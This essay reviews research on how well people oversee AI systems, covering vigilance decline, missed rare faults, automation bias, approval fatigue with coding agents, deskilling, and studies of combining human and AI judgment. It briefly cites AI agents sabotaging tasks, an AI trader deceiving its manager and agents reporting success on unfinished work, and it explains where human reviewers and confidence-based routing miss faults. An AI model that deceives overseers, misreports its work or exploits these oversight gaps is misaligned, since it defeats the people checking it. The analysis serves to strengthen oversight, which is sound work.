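An auditor who has learned to recognise a hidden flaw may work for months without meeting one. Psychologists have described three effects that make people likely to miss the flaw when it does appear. Their attention slips the longer they keep watch, they become reluctant to report something they rarely find, and they rely on a machine that has been right so far. The effects are easy to confuse because each leads to a missed flaw, but a remedy for one can be useless against another.

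### Watching for a long time

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen watching radar screens were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed. A clock hand moved in regular steps, and people had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, a pattern known as the classic vigilance decrement.

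Mackworth also looked for remedies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A course that tells reviewers to stay alert is therefore unlikely to work.

Whether practice could do more depends on what goes wrong during a watch. People may become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, which is a loss of sensitivity (*d*′). They may see the difference just as well but want more evidence before they report it, which is a shift in their criterion. Or they may stop looking. Practice can improve sensitivity. One researcher reported at a 1961 symposium that people caught more signals and raised fewer false alarms from one day to the next. But psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether sensitivity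 falls during a watch, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies in which only criterion shifts and lapses of attention reliably accounted for the decline. If that is right, practice at recognising faults would make a reviewer better throughout a shift but would not stop them getting worse towards the end. Meditation is meant to reduce the lapses, though it seems to improve attention only a little.

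Many overseers are less exposed to this problem than radar operators. Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment, but code stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that specialists reading mammograms mostly did better as time went on. It suggests this is because the images do not vanish, the readers set their own pace, and they may care more about finding disease than volunteers do about finding a double jump.

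European rules make airport security screeners stop or change tasks after 20 minutes of examining X-ray images, and two studies have tested longer sessions. In Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), screeners' performance did not fall during an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* reports a four-month field study at an international airport, in which 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time and 19 kept to 20 minutes. The hit rate held steady when the load was low or average, but when the load was high, the screeners sped up and missed more. So a person who watches an agent act in real time probably needs breaks, but for someone who reviews finished work at their own pace, limiting the amount of work may matter more than limiting the hours.

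### Looking for something rare

Rare faults are hard to catch even at the start of a shift. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

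People may miss even rarer targets much more often. APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs of a phone game in which players look for 78 kinds of banned item in X-rayed luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

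This low-prevalence effect comes mainly from a change in people's criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made no significant difference to sensitivity (*g* = 0.13), but it shifted the criterion towards "nothing there" by 1.80 standard deviations. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so the true shift is probably smaller, though still likely large.

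The criterion, *c*, has a formula that uses the same two rates as *d*′:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer refuses 93% of the dangerous requests and 7% of the harmless ones, which gives a *c* of 0 and a *d*′ of about 2.95. If *c* rises to 0.95 while *d*′ stays the same, the reviewer refuses 70% of the dangerous requests and 0.8% of the harmless ones. On average, 3 dangerous requests now get through instead of 0.7, but the reviewer refuses only about 8 harmless requests instead of 69.

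The reviewer who refuses less makes far fewer mistakes in total. The shift is therefore reasonable if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and it does damage only if missing a dangerous request is more than about 27 times as harmful as refusing a harmless one. It surely is when a command could wipe a company's database. Telling reviewers which mistake is worse, and rewarding them accordingly, might move the criterion back. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that giving unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, although prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

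A more reliable AI system is still an improvement, even if it makes its overseer worse at catching faults. At the 2005 miss rates, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if 500 of the images contained one, but only 3 if 10 did. The human check contributes less in the second case, catching 7 targets instead of 465. An organisation is at risk if it assumes that its reviewers will catch 93% of rare faults because they caught 93% of common ones.

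Experience does little to protect people from this effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices, and earlier studies had found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

Feedback can make people even more reluctant to report a target, as it did in studies where they were told after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people are almost always told that there was nothing to find, so they learn to expect nothing. This complicates the case for giving reviewers fast feedback, because repeatedly hearing that routine approvals were fine could teach them to approve the next one. An employer could avoid this by giving feedback in separate practice sessions where faults are common.

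### Planted targets and second readers

Wolfe and colleagues then tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms.

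*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists more remedies with disappointing results. Tracking people's eyes and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at did not help. Asking people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether the target was there, did eliminate the effect. But this method flags something in every bag, and the effect returned when people then had to decide whether the flagged item was a real target.

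In Becker's first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 real trials contained a T. In one block, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either scattered through the block or grouped in the middle. Both arrangements helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. This is better than Wolfe's result, because the students had not simply become more willing to say yes.

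In later experiments, when students had to look for both a T and an O, planted targets mainly helped them find whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Planting targets helped more by making targets seem common than by providing feedback.

Airports already use this method. In Threat Image Projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that screeners would otherwise get hardly any feedback, because real threats are rare. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues say that agencies have used the system mainly to train and monitor staff, and that any direct benefit from making threats seem more common would be a bonus.

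Planting enough faults to counter the effect could take a lot of work. The scattered trials in Becker's experiment raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. One planted danger in 200 requests would give a reviewer regular practice, but at 0.5%, danger may still seem rare. To reach 10%, the company would have to add about 22 dangerous-looking requests to every 200 real ones. The planted requests would also have to cover each kind of danger, because the benefit may not spread from one kind to another.

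An alternative to planting test cases is to add a second reader. If two reviewers each miss 30% of the faults, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. But when faults are rare, both reviewers lean towards approving, so they may well miss the same hard cases. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Neither method is clearly better in general, and adding a second reader means paying another salary.

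### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias produces omission errors, when people miss a problem the system did not flag, and commission errors, when they follow its wrong advice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 research review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects novices and experts, as well as teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

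Knowing that they should pay attention isn't enough to keep people alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, who had been testing its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, though he admitted that this was not a recommended use. Pilots have far more training than drivers, but Kahn and colleagues conclude that the design of cockpit systems contributes to automation bias (relying too much on an automated system) even among pilots.

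Training that lets people experience failures has done better than warnings. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

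In the main session, the aid worked perfectly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group seems to have learned about as much from a single failure on the job as the second had learned from training. Each group had only about ten people, but the first difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

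Finally, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Students who had experienced missed alarms were as likely to follow it as the others. They had learned to watch the system when the aid was silent, but not to doubt the aid's advice. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students who had received wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful when the aid was silent.

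Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey showed in *Misuse of automation* that experiencing a wrong diagnosis from an aid can reduce later commission errors. They gave 88 students a similar task, and the aid gave half of them one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis. Only 4.5% of the students who had already seen it fail followed the advice, compared with 20.4% of the others.

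| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Almost all of the difference came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses in between. After twenty, the groups differed by one person. The groups were small, so the narrower gap could be chance, and students who had seen a failure kept checking slightly more of the relevant readings throughout (97% against 92%). But an overseer may see thousands of correct outputs between failures, and this experiment gives little reason to expect the effect of one early failure to last that long.

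Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, five had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong, but four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. A company that measures only whether its reviewers open every file would count such people as careful.

Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent the bias is right if "prevented" means eliminated, but experience of failures clearly reduced it, at least within the same day. The lesson also seems narrow, so an employer would have to expose reviewers repeatedly to each way an agent can fail, such as staying silent about a fault, giving a wrong explanation or reporting success on unfinished work.

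### Approving agents' requests

People who use coding agents call the problem "approval fatigue." After approving many requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Testers in Anthropic's experiment with the swapped command showed something like it, since they refused less often later in a session.

All three effects could have contributed. Testers may have grown tired or bored, although the requests waited for an answer, unlike the signals in Mackworth's experiment. Nearly every request was harmless, which would shift their criterion towards approval. Each safe request also gave them another reason to trust the agent. A record of how often testers refused harmless commands, and how long they spent on each command, would help to separate these explanations. If they read as carefully as before but refused fewer commands of every kind, their criterion had moved, but if they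 spent only a second on each, they had probably stopped reading.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that present designs make it nearly impossible for users to follow everything an agent does while also getting their own work done. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are hard to train away because they are a sensible way to save time when the agent is usually right.

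Tired users could also distort an agent's training, much as raters who favour confident answers can. The paper warns that if developers count careless approvals as a sign of good work, they may reward summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next user even less careful. It does not show that this has happened. Before training on approvals, developers could guard against the risk by comparing a sample of them with the verdicts of rested specialists.

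### Losing the skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this to AI and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer".

That result could have three causes. A person may lose a skill they once had, which is deskilling in the strict sense. A beginner who always works with an agent may never acquire the skill. An expert may still have the skill but not use it, because the agent's answer looks good enough. Closer attention would fix the third problem at once, but the first two would take months of practice to repair.

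The paper cites evidence of reduced vigilance, weaker critical thinking and overreliance, but much of it does not distinguish among them. For example, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, but they may only have been putting in less effort, so this does not show that they had become worse writers. Users also say that their skills are slipping, but people are poor judges of their own performance with AI tools. The best test would measure how well reviewers find faults without AI, randomly assign some of them to use it every day for six months, and then test everyone again without it.

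Even so, deskilling is a reasonable worry. The expert pianists who kept practising into old age illustrate that skills need upkeep, and someone who no longer writes code will get little practice at the work they have to judge. The worry is greatest for beginners, because an organisation that gives all its routine work to agents may have no experts left in ten years to review that work.

The paper recommends that people regularly do their underlying task without AI. If an agent doubles a programmer's output, working without it one day in ten reduces total output by only 5%. But one day in ten may be too little to maintain a skill, and writing code unaided may not keep a person good at finding faults in someone else's code.

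### Training the person or changing the task

Training is worthwhile where overseers lack knowledge or experience. Practice can teach them what a fault looks like, staged failures can teach them that an aid can fail in a particular way, and regular unaided work can probably maintain their skill. Staged failures need repeating because their measured benefits are narrow and these experiments did not test whether people stay wary for months.

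Training does much less to stop attention from falling over a long watch, or to stop people from becoming less willing to report faults when faults are rare. Employers have to change the conditions that cause these problems by limiting workload, giving breaks to people who monitor in real time, and planting realistic faults. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes other changes to the task. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, approve a complete piece of work instead of each step, and answer only the requests that need human judgment. Software could check the rest, which is roughly what Anthropic did when it replaced routine manual approval. With fewer harmless requests to read, reviewers would have more time for each one, and dangerous requests would make up a larger share of what they saw.

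Changes to the task can fail as well. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks on drivers' attention. According to Kahn and colleagues, drivers could easily ignore the instructions and opt out of some of the safety features, and the American road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later. Companies therefore need to test a new approval screen as they would a training course, by planting faults and counting how many of them people catch.

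## How well do people judge AI outputs today, alone and with AI help?

A company can plant faults and count how many its reviewers catch, but the count doesn't show whether an AI checker would have caught the same ones. Reviewers are most clearly worth having if they and the AI together judge better than either does alone, which researchers call complementarity. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations tended to beat both where people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

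### People on their own

Three teams have compared people with AI on large sets of tasks that resemble oversight. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers asked people whether 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions from nine existing sources, covering factual knowledge, long documents, hard science and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including transcripts in which an AI agent might be sabotaging its task and instructions that a household robot should refuse.

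All three teams recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. The figures below use the most common answer among the people who judged each item.

| Study | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The near tie in the last row partly reflects how Shi and colleagues chose their tasks. They wanted tests on which both people and AI make mistakes, so they kept only those on which their screening model scored below 70%. They considered more than forty tests, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that AI already did too well. On a test of spotting backdoors hidden in code, for example, AI scored 95.8%. Overseers also have to do this kind of work, so the AI's lead across the whole job is probably larger than three points. The models in the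 last two rows were also not their developers' strongest.

These results come from people whom a company can hire online for about $15 an hour, rather than from professional auditors or other more skilled judges. Xu and colleagues' raters got 44.3% of the graduate-level science questions right, which is little evidence of how a physicist would do on the physics questions. People did better than the AI on only one of the nine sources, a deception test, and by only one item out of 60.

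### Opportunity and risk

Two judges with similar scores are worth combining only if they make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues therefore measure two quantities. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of items that people get right and the model gets wrong. The risk, *R*, is the share that the model gets right and people get wrong. A perfect selector, which always picked the right answer when either side had it, would score

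accuracy of perfect selection = model's accuracy + Ω.

The selector's gain over the better of people and the model alone is the smaller of Ω and *R*. If *R* were zero, people would be right whenever the model was, so a company could always use the people's answer without a selector.

On 12.7% of all items, groups of three people working without help were right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong. On another 15.5%, Sonnet was right and the groups were wrong. Sonnet alone scored 65.3%, so choosing the right answer whenever either side had it would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. If the two sides' mistakes had been unrelated, the groups would have been right on 62.5% of Sonnet's errors, or 21.7% of all items. The actual 12.7% is much lower because items that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too.

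People were still a better second opinion than another AI. On the held-out test items, picking the right answer whenever either Sonnet or Google's Gemini 3 Flash had it would score 74.9%, while doing the same with people and either model would score 78 or 79%. Selection is limited to the two existing answers, but *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person and an AI who exchange information may settle on an answer that neither first proposed. Together, they could in principle correctly answer some items that each got wrong alone.

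Some of the opportunity arises because people and Sonnet differ in how readily they raise an alarm, rather than because one has better judgment. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet also correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, while people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. On reports from an AI share trader, Sonnet was the overly suspicious one. It wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people had judged correctly, though it also caught four deceptive reports that people missed.

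The answer key is also weaker for some items. In about a fifth of the set, raters had to judge which of two replies a particular user preferred without having seen that user's earlier conversation.

### An early success, reconsidered

AI-assisted oversight first looked promising in a test of "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose questions on which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model, and the researchers check those answers against the experts'. Bowman and colleagues ran the test in 2022 and found that people who could talk to a model did better than people or the model alone, on both factual questions and reading comprehension.

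A team can achieve this without anyone checking the model's work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions with four options each, and a model gets 70% right on any kind of question. Alone, the person would score about 48 by guessing the rest. If they answer the 30 themselves and accept the model's answers to the other 70, the team will score 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79. But if the next model gets 98% of those 30 questions right, the person's knowledge will add less than one point.

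Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data and suspect that the gains came from combining people's knowledge with the model's, rather than from cross-examining the model. On the factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and people who got it wrong had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had produced the gains, longer conversations should have gone with better answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because people probably ask more about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. The pattern did not appear in the reading test, so combined knowledge may not explain that result.

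Recchia and colleagues then tested people on subjects they were expected to know little about. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants could question the model for as long as they liked but could not search the web. They were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's original answers.

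Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better than the other half on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

### Help that removes corrections

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help. In the first, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each, and the rater chose one. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The rater could edit those answers and had to answer the remaining questions.

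The table shows what happened with Sonnet's list. The right-hand column follows from the accuracies that the researchers report.

| Share of all items | People unaided | People with Sonnet's list |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only people right (opportunity) | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right (risk) | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| People's accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
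| Accuracy of perfect selection | 78.0% | 72.4% |

With Sonnet's help, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, but their accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would consider Gemini's help a modest success, even though people corrected about 40% fewer of its errors.

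Raters could not see which answer Sonnet favoured, so they were not simply deferring to it. Yet on a deception test, when Sonnet's favourite was wrong but its list included the right answer, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. They may have found the wrong answer more convincing because Sonnet had argued for it better. In one case, an AI trader had bought shares after an insider tip and told its manager that it had considered the tip. According to the answer key, this was honest, and all three unaided raters agreed. All three raters with Sonnet's list called it deceptive, although they were less confident than the unaided ones.

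These comparisons do not prove that the help caused the change. The researchers collected each condition in separate Prolific studies, and there is no record that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also tiny. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, accuracy was lower with help (81.2% and 84.9%) than without it (89.7%), but all the unaided judgments on household tasks came from just 11 people, who may simply have been unusually careful.

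On one set of 300 factual questions, Sonnet's help was also worse than it needed to be, because Sonnet could not search the web when it wrote the list. Accuracy on those questions dropped by 26 points, and without them the list would have raised overall accuracy by about one point. But those questions can't explain most of the lost corrections. People with the list made about 220 fewer corrections across all the questions, and Sonnet got only about 60 of the 300 wrong when it answered by itself with search.

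Xu and colleagues had found a milder version of the same pattern. They gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. This is technically complementarity, but the margin is less than one of the 122 test items. People improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Splitting questions into parts helped with reading and factual questions but not with three deception tests, because the parts focused on what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

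### Evidence without a verdict

AI help may do less damage if it leaves out the conclusion. The AI fact-checker in *Human-AI Complementarity* searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The paper compared groups of raters who saw different parts of this output, using 280 sentences about which the AI was unsure.

Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters with no help. They did better than unaided raters when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). This makes sense, because a quotation from a reliable website can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but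 did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

Evidence alone was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly improved average accuracy (*p* = 0.023). Its advantage is plausible but uncertain, because nine independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result by chance about 37% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues studied the reverse order, in which people saw the verdict first and then looked for evidence. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, on much the same subjects as before. For each question, people read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also got a list from GPT-4 of things to look up. After their research, people on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, while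 GPT-4's own accuracy was 75%.

The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. People who started out believing the AI seem to have taken support for any of its claims as support for its conclusion. The last 39 participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the bias.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. If seeing the answers made no difference, the chance that the top two of all 116 people would both be among these ten is below 1%. This is weak evidence at most, because the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards and had recruited the ten separately. If the effect is real, it would be harmful, because seeing an AI's answer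 would raise the weakest reviewers to the AI's level but also lower the best ones to it.

### Which items should go to a person?

An organisation can also leave people unaided and choose between their answer and the AI's, usually by using the AI's answer when the AI is confident and a person's when it is not. In the fact-checking study, the AI rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was measured by how often the ratings agreed. On the 280 least certain sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's answers for only those sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

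The gain has a simple formula:

gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items).

Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points. If training made people 10 points more accurate on those sentences, the whole system would improve by another 1.5 points. Better judges matter more when the AI sends them a larger share of the work, or when mistakes on the cases it sends do more harm.

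This was the most favourable of the three results, and the researchers chose their cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain. When Xu and colleagues set the cut-offs on separate items, the gain was 0.4 points. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of models, tasks and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people alone or AI alone, whichever was higher.

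The method fails when an AI is confidently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people had judged correctly, so the system never used the people's answers. Three selection methods, two of which used the question's content instead of confidence, all missed the same 59% or so of available human corrections on the safety and deception tests, but only 3 or 4% on the other tests. Such a system would waste a well-trained overseer's skill, because it would not use their answers in the cases where they mattered most.

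### What do these studies say about training?

None of these teams set out to measure the effect of training, and most participants got very little training. The fact-checkers in *Human-AI Complementarity* took a short tutorial and had to pass a quiz. Those with AI help also read a warning that the assistant could be wrong, but still relied on it too much. The people who questioned GPT-3.5 spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial that taught them to ask about specific facts and to restart the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

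Some people seem to have used these techniques well. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had first got it wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from what the model said, or both. In another 20, the model had simply given the right answer this time. Everyone took the tutorial, so it is unclear how many of the 40 would have succeeded without it. The researchers also warn that looking for contradictions will not work against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

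The best evidence that people improve comes from practice. The fact-checking team used the same pool of raters for several rounds, and unaided individual accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. Raters made about 30% fewer mistakes but were still less accurate than the AI, which scored 87.7%. However, the team did not assign anyone to practise, and weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds, which would also raise accuracy.

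Practice also changed which kinds of help were useful. In the last round, quotations and search results no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A company that trains its reviewers would therefore need to retest its AI assistance afterwards.

Researchers have barely tested whether expertise helps people judge AI outputs. Among Recchia's freelancers, professional experience in medicine or law did not significantly predict better answers. But only 16 people in the whole study had a medical background and 10 a legal one. The analysis also pooled all the questions, including those about contracts and Lojban, so it could have missed a surgeon's advantage on questions about surgery. In the earlier experiment, people who were better with numbers did slightly better (a correlation of 0.25), while scores on a test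 of resisting tempting wrong answers did not predict performance. Each person answered only four questions, so their results were too noisy to reveal anything but a strong relationship.

The fact-checking study used specially trained people in two roles, but it did not measure their accuracy. Three people trained in fact-checking judged every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. A separate group, who had completed a detailed fact-checking tutorial, wrote the example fact-checks and gave the preference ratings used to train the AI. The researchers evidently trusted both groups more than ordinary raters, but the study cannot measure how much better the first group is because it treats that group's verdicts as correct.

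None of the four studies randomly assigned overseers to training or no training. Recchia and colleagues did randomise the two-sided arguments and the research lists, but those are aids that people use during the task, not training. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites 2023 work by Pinski and colleagues as a reason to think that people and AI work together better when the team has been trained on the strengths and weaknesses of each, but none of the four studies tested this on overseers.

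In the missing experiment, researchers would randomly assign reviewers either to a course on the mistakes AI systems make or to an equally long course on something else. They would then test everyone on the same AI outputs in three ways: without help, with evidence only, and with the AI's verdict. They would have to report accuracy separately for the outputs the AI judged wrongly, because a course that only taught people to agree with a good model would also raise their overall score. Some months later, they would repeat the test with a newer model to see whether reviewers had learned to recognise mistakes in general or only those typical of the old model.

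## How much more would a trained overseer catch?

Nobody has run that experiment, but a rough calculation can show what a good result would be worth. It uses signal detection theory, which is where the sensitivity measure *d*′ comes from. The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in a reviewer. Suspicion of sound outputs follows a bell curve, and suspicion of faulty ones follows a second curve of the same width, with a mean *d*′ standard deviations higher. The curves overlap, so some sound work looks worse than some faulty work. The reviewer flags everything above a threshold, and lowering the threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this model for scoring how well people check AI-assisted work.

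Rearranging the formula for *d*′ gives the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags:

hit rate = Φ(*d*′ + *z*(false-alarm rate)),

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

### An illustration

The numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose an untrained reviewer has a *d*′ of 1.0 and flags 10% of sound outputs. The *z* of 10% is −1.28, so the reviewer flags Φ(1.0 − 1.28), or 39%, of the faulty ones.

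To turn a training effect into a change in *d*′, we also need to know how much *d*′ varies among reviewers. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the average debiasing course (*g* = 0.26) adds 0.13, and the reviewer catches 44%. A gain of 1.0, roughly what Bishop's critical thinking students kept on four common errors, adds 0.5, and the reviewer catches 59%.

Now suppose 10 outputs in 10,000 are faulty. The table also includes two alternatives to training, explained below. Each row has about 1,000 false alarms.

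| Who reviews | *d*′ | Faults caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained reviewer | 1.00 | 3.9 |
| One trained reviewer, *g* = 0.26 | 1.13 | 4.4 |
| One trained reviewer, *g* = 1.0 | 1.50 | 5.9 |
| Three untrained reviewers averaged, errors correlated at 0.4 | 1.29 | 5.0 |
| Three untrained reviewers averaged, independent errors | 1.73 | 6.7 |
| One untrained reviewer from the top tenth on a good test | 1.53 | 6.0 |

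Even after the better course, someone would have to look again at about 1,000 flagged outputs to find six real faults.

The biggest assumption is that the whole training effect carries over to reviewing AI outputs, which almost no study has tested. If only a third of the average course's effect carried over, the catch rate would rise from 38.9% to 40.6%. The standard deviation of 0.5 is also a guess. If it were 1.0, the average course would raise the catch rate to 49%.

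*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* avoids that guess because it measured the change in *d*′ directly. Half an hour of teaching raised the *d*′ of 32 analysts by 0.36, and the same gain would take the reviewer in the example to 53%. But the analysts were tested right after the lesson, on the kind of images it had covered.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers keep flagging 10% of sound work, although people who rarely find a fault usually become less willing to report one. A reviewer who flagged only 1% would raise about 100 false alarms but catch just 9% of the faults, or 12% after the average course. Which threshold is better depends on the costs. If we count only the costs of mistakes, the formula that Peh and colleagues give for the best threshold becomes

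β = (sound items ÷ faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss),

where β is how many times likelier a borderline level of suspicion is to come from a faulty item than from a sound one, if both were equally common. For the untrained reviewer who flags 10%, β is about 2.2. With 999 sound outputs for every faulty one, that threshold is right only if missing a fault costs about 460 times as much as a false alarm. This may be true of a command that could destroy a database, but not of a clumsy paragraph.

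### Averaging several reviewers

A company could instead have three untrained people rate how suspicious each output looks, then average their ratings. Averaging cancels some of the mistakes that only one of them makes. For *n* equally good reviewers whose errors have a correlation of ρ,

*d*′ (team) = *d*′ × √[*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)].

Three reviewers with independent errors would catch 67% of the faults. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, they would catch about 50%, and even an unlimited number of reviewers could catch only 62%, because they would all miss some of the same faults.

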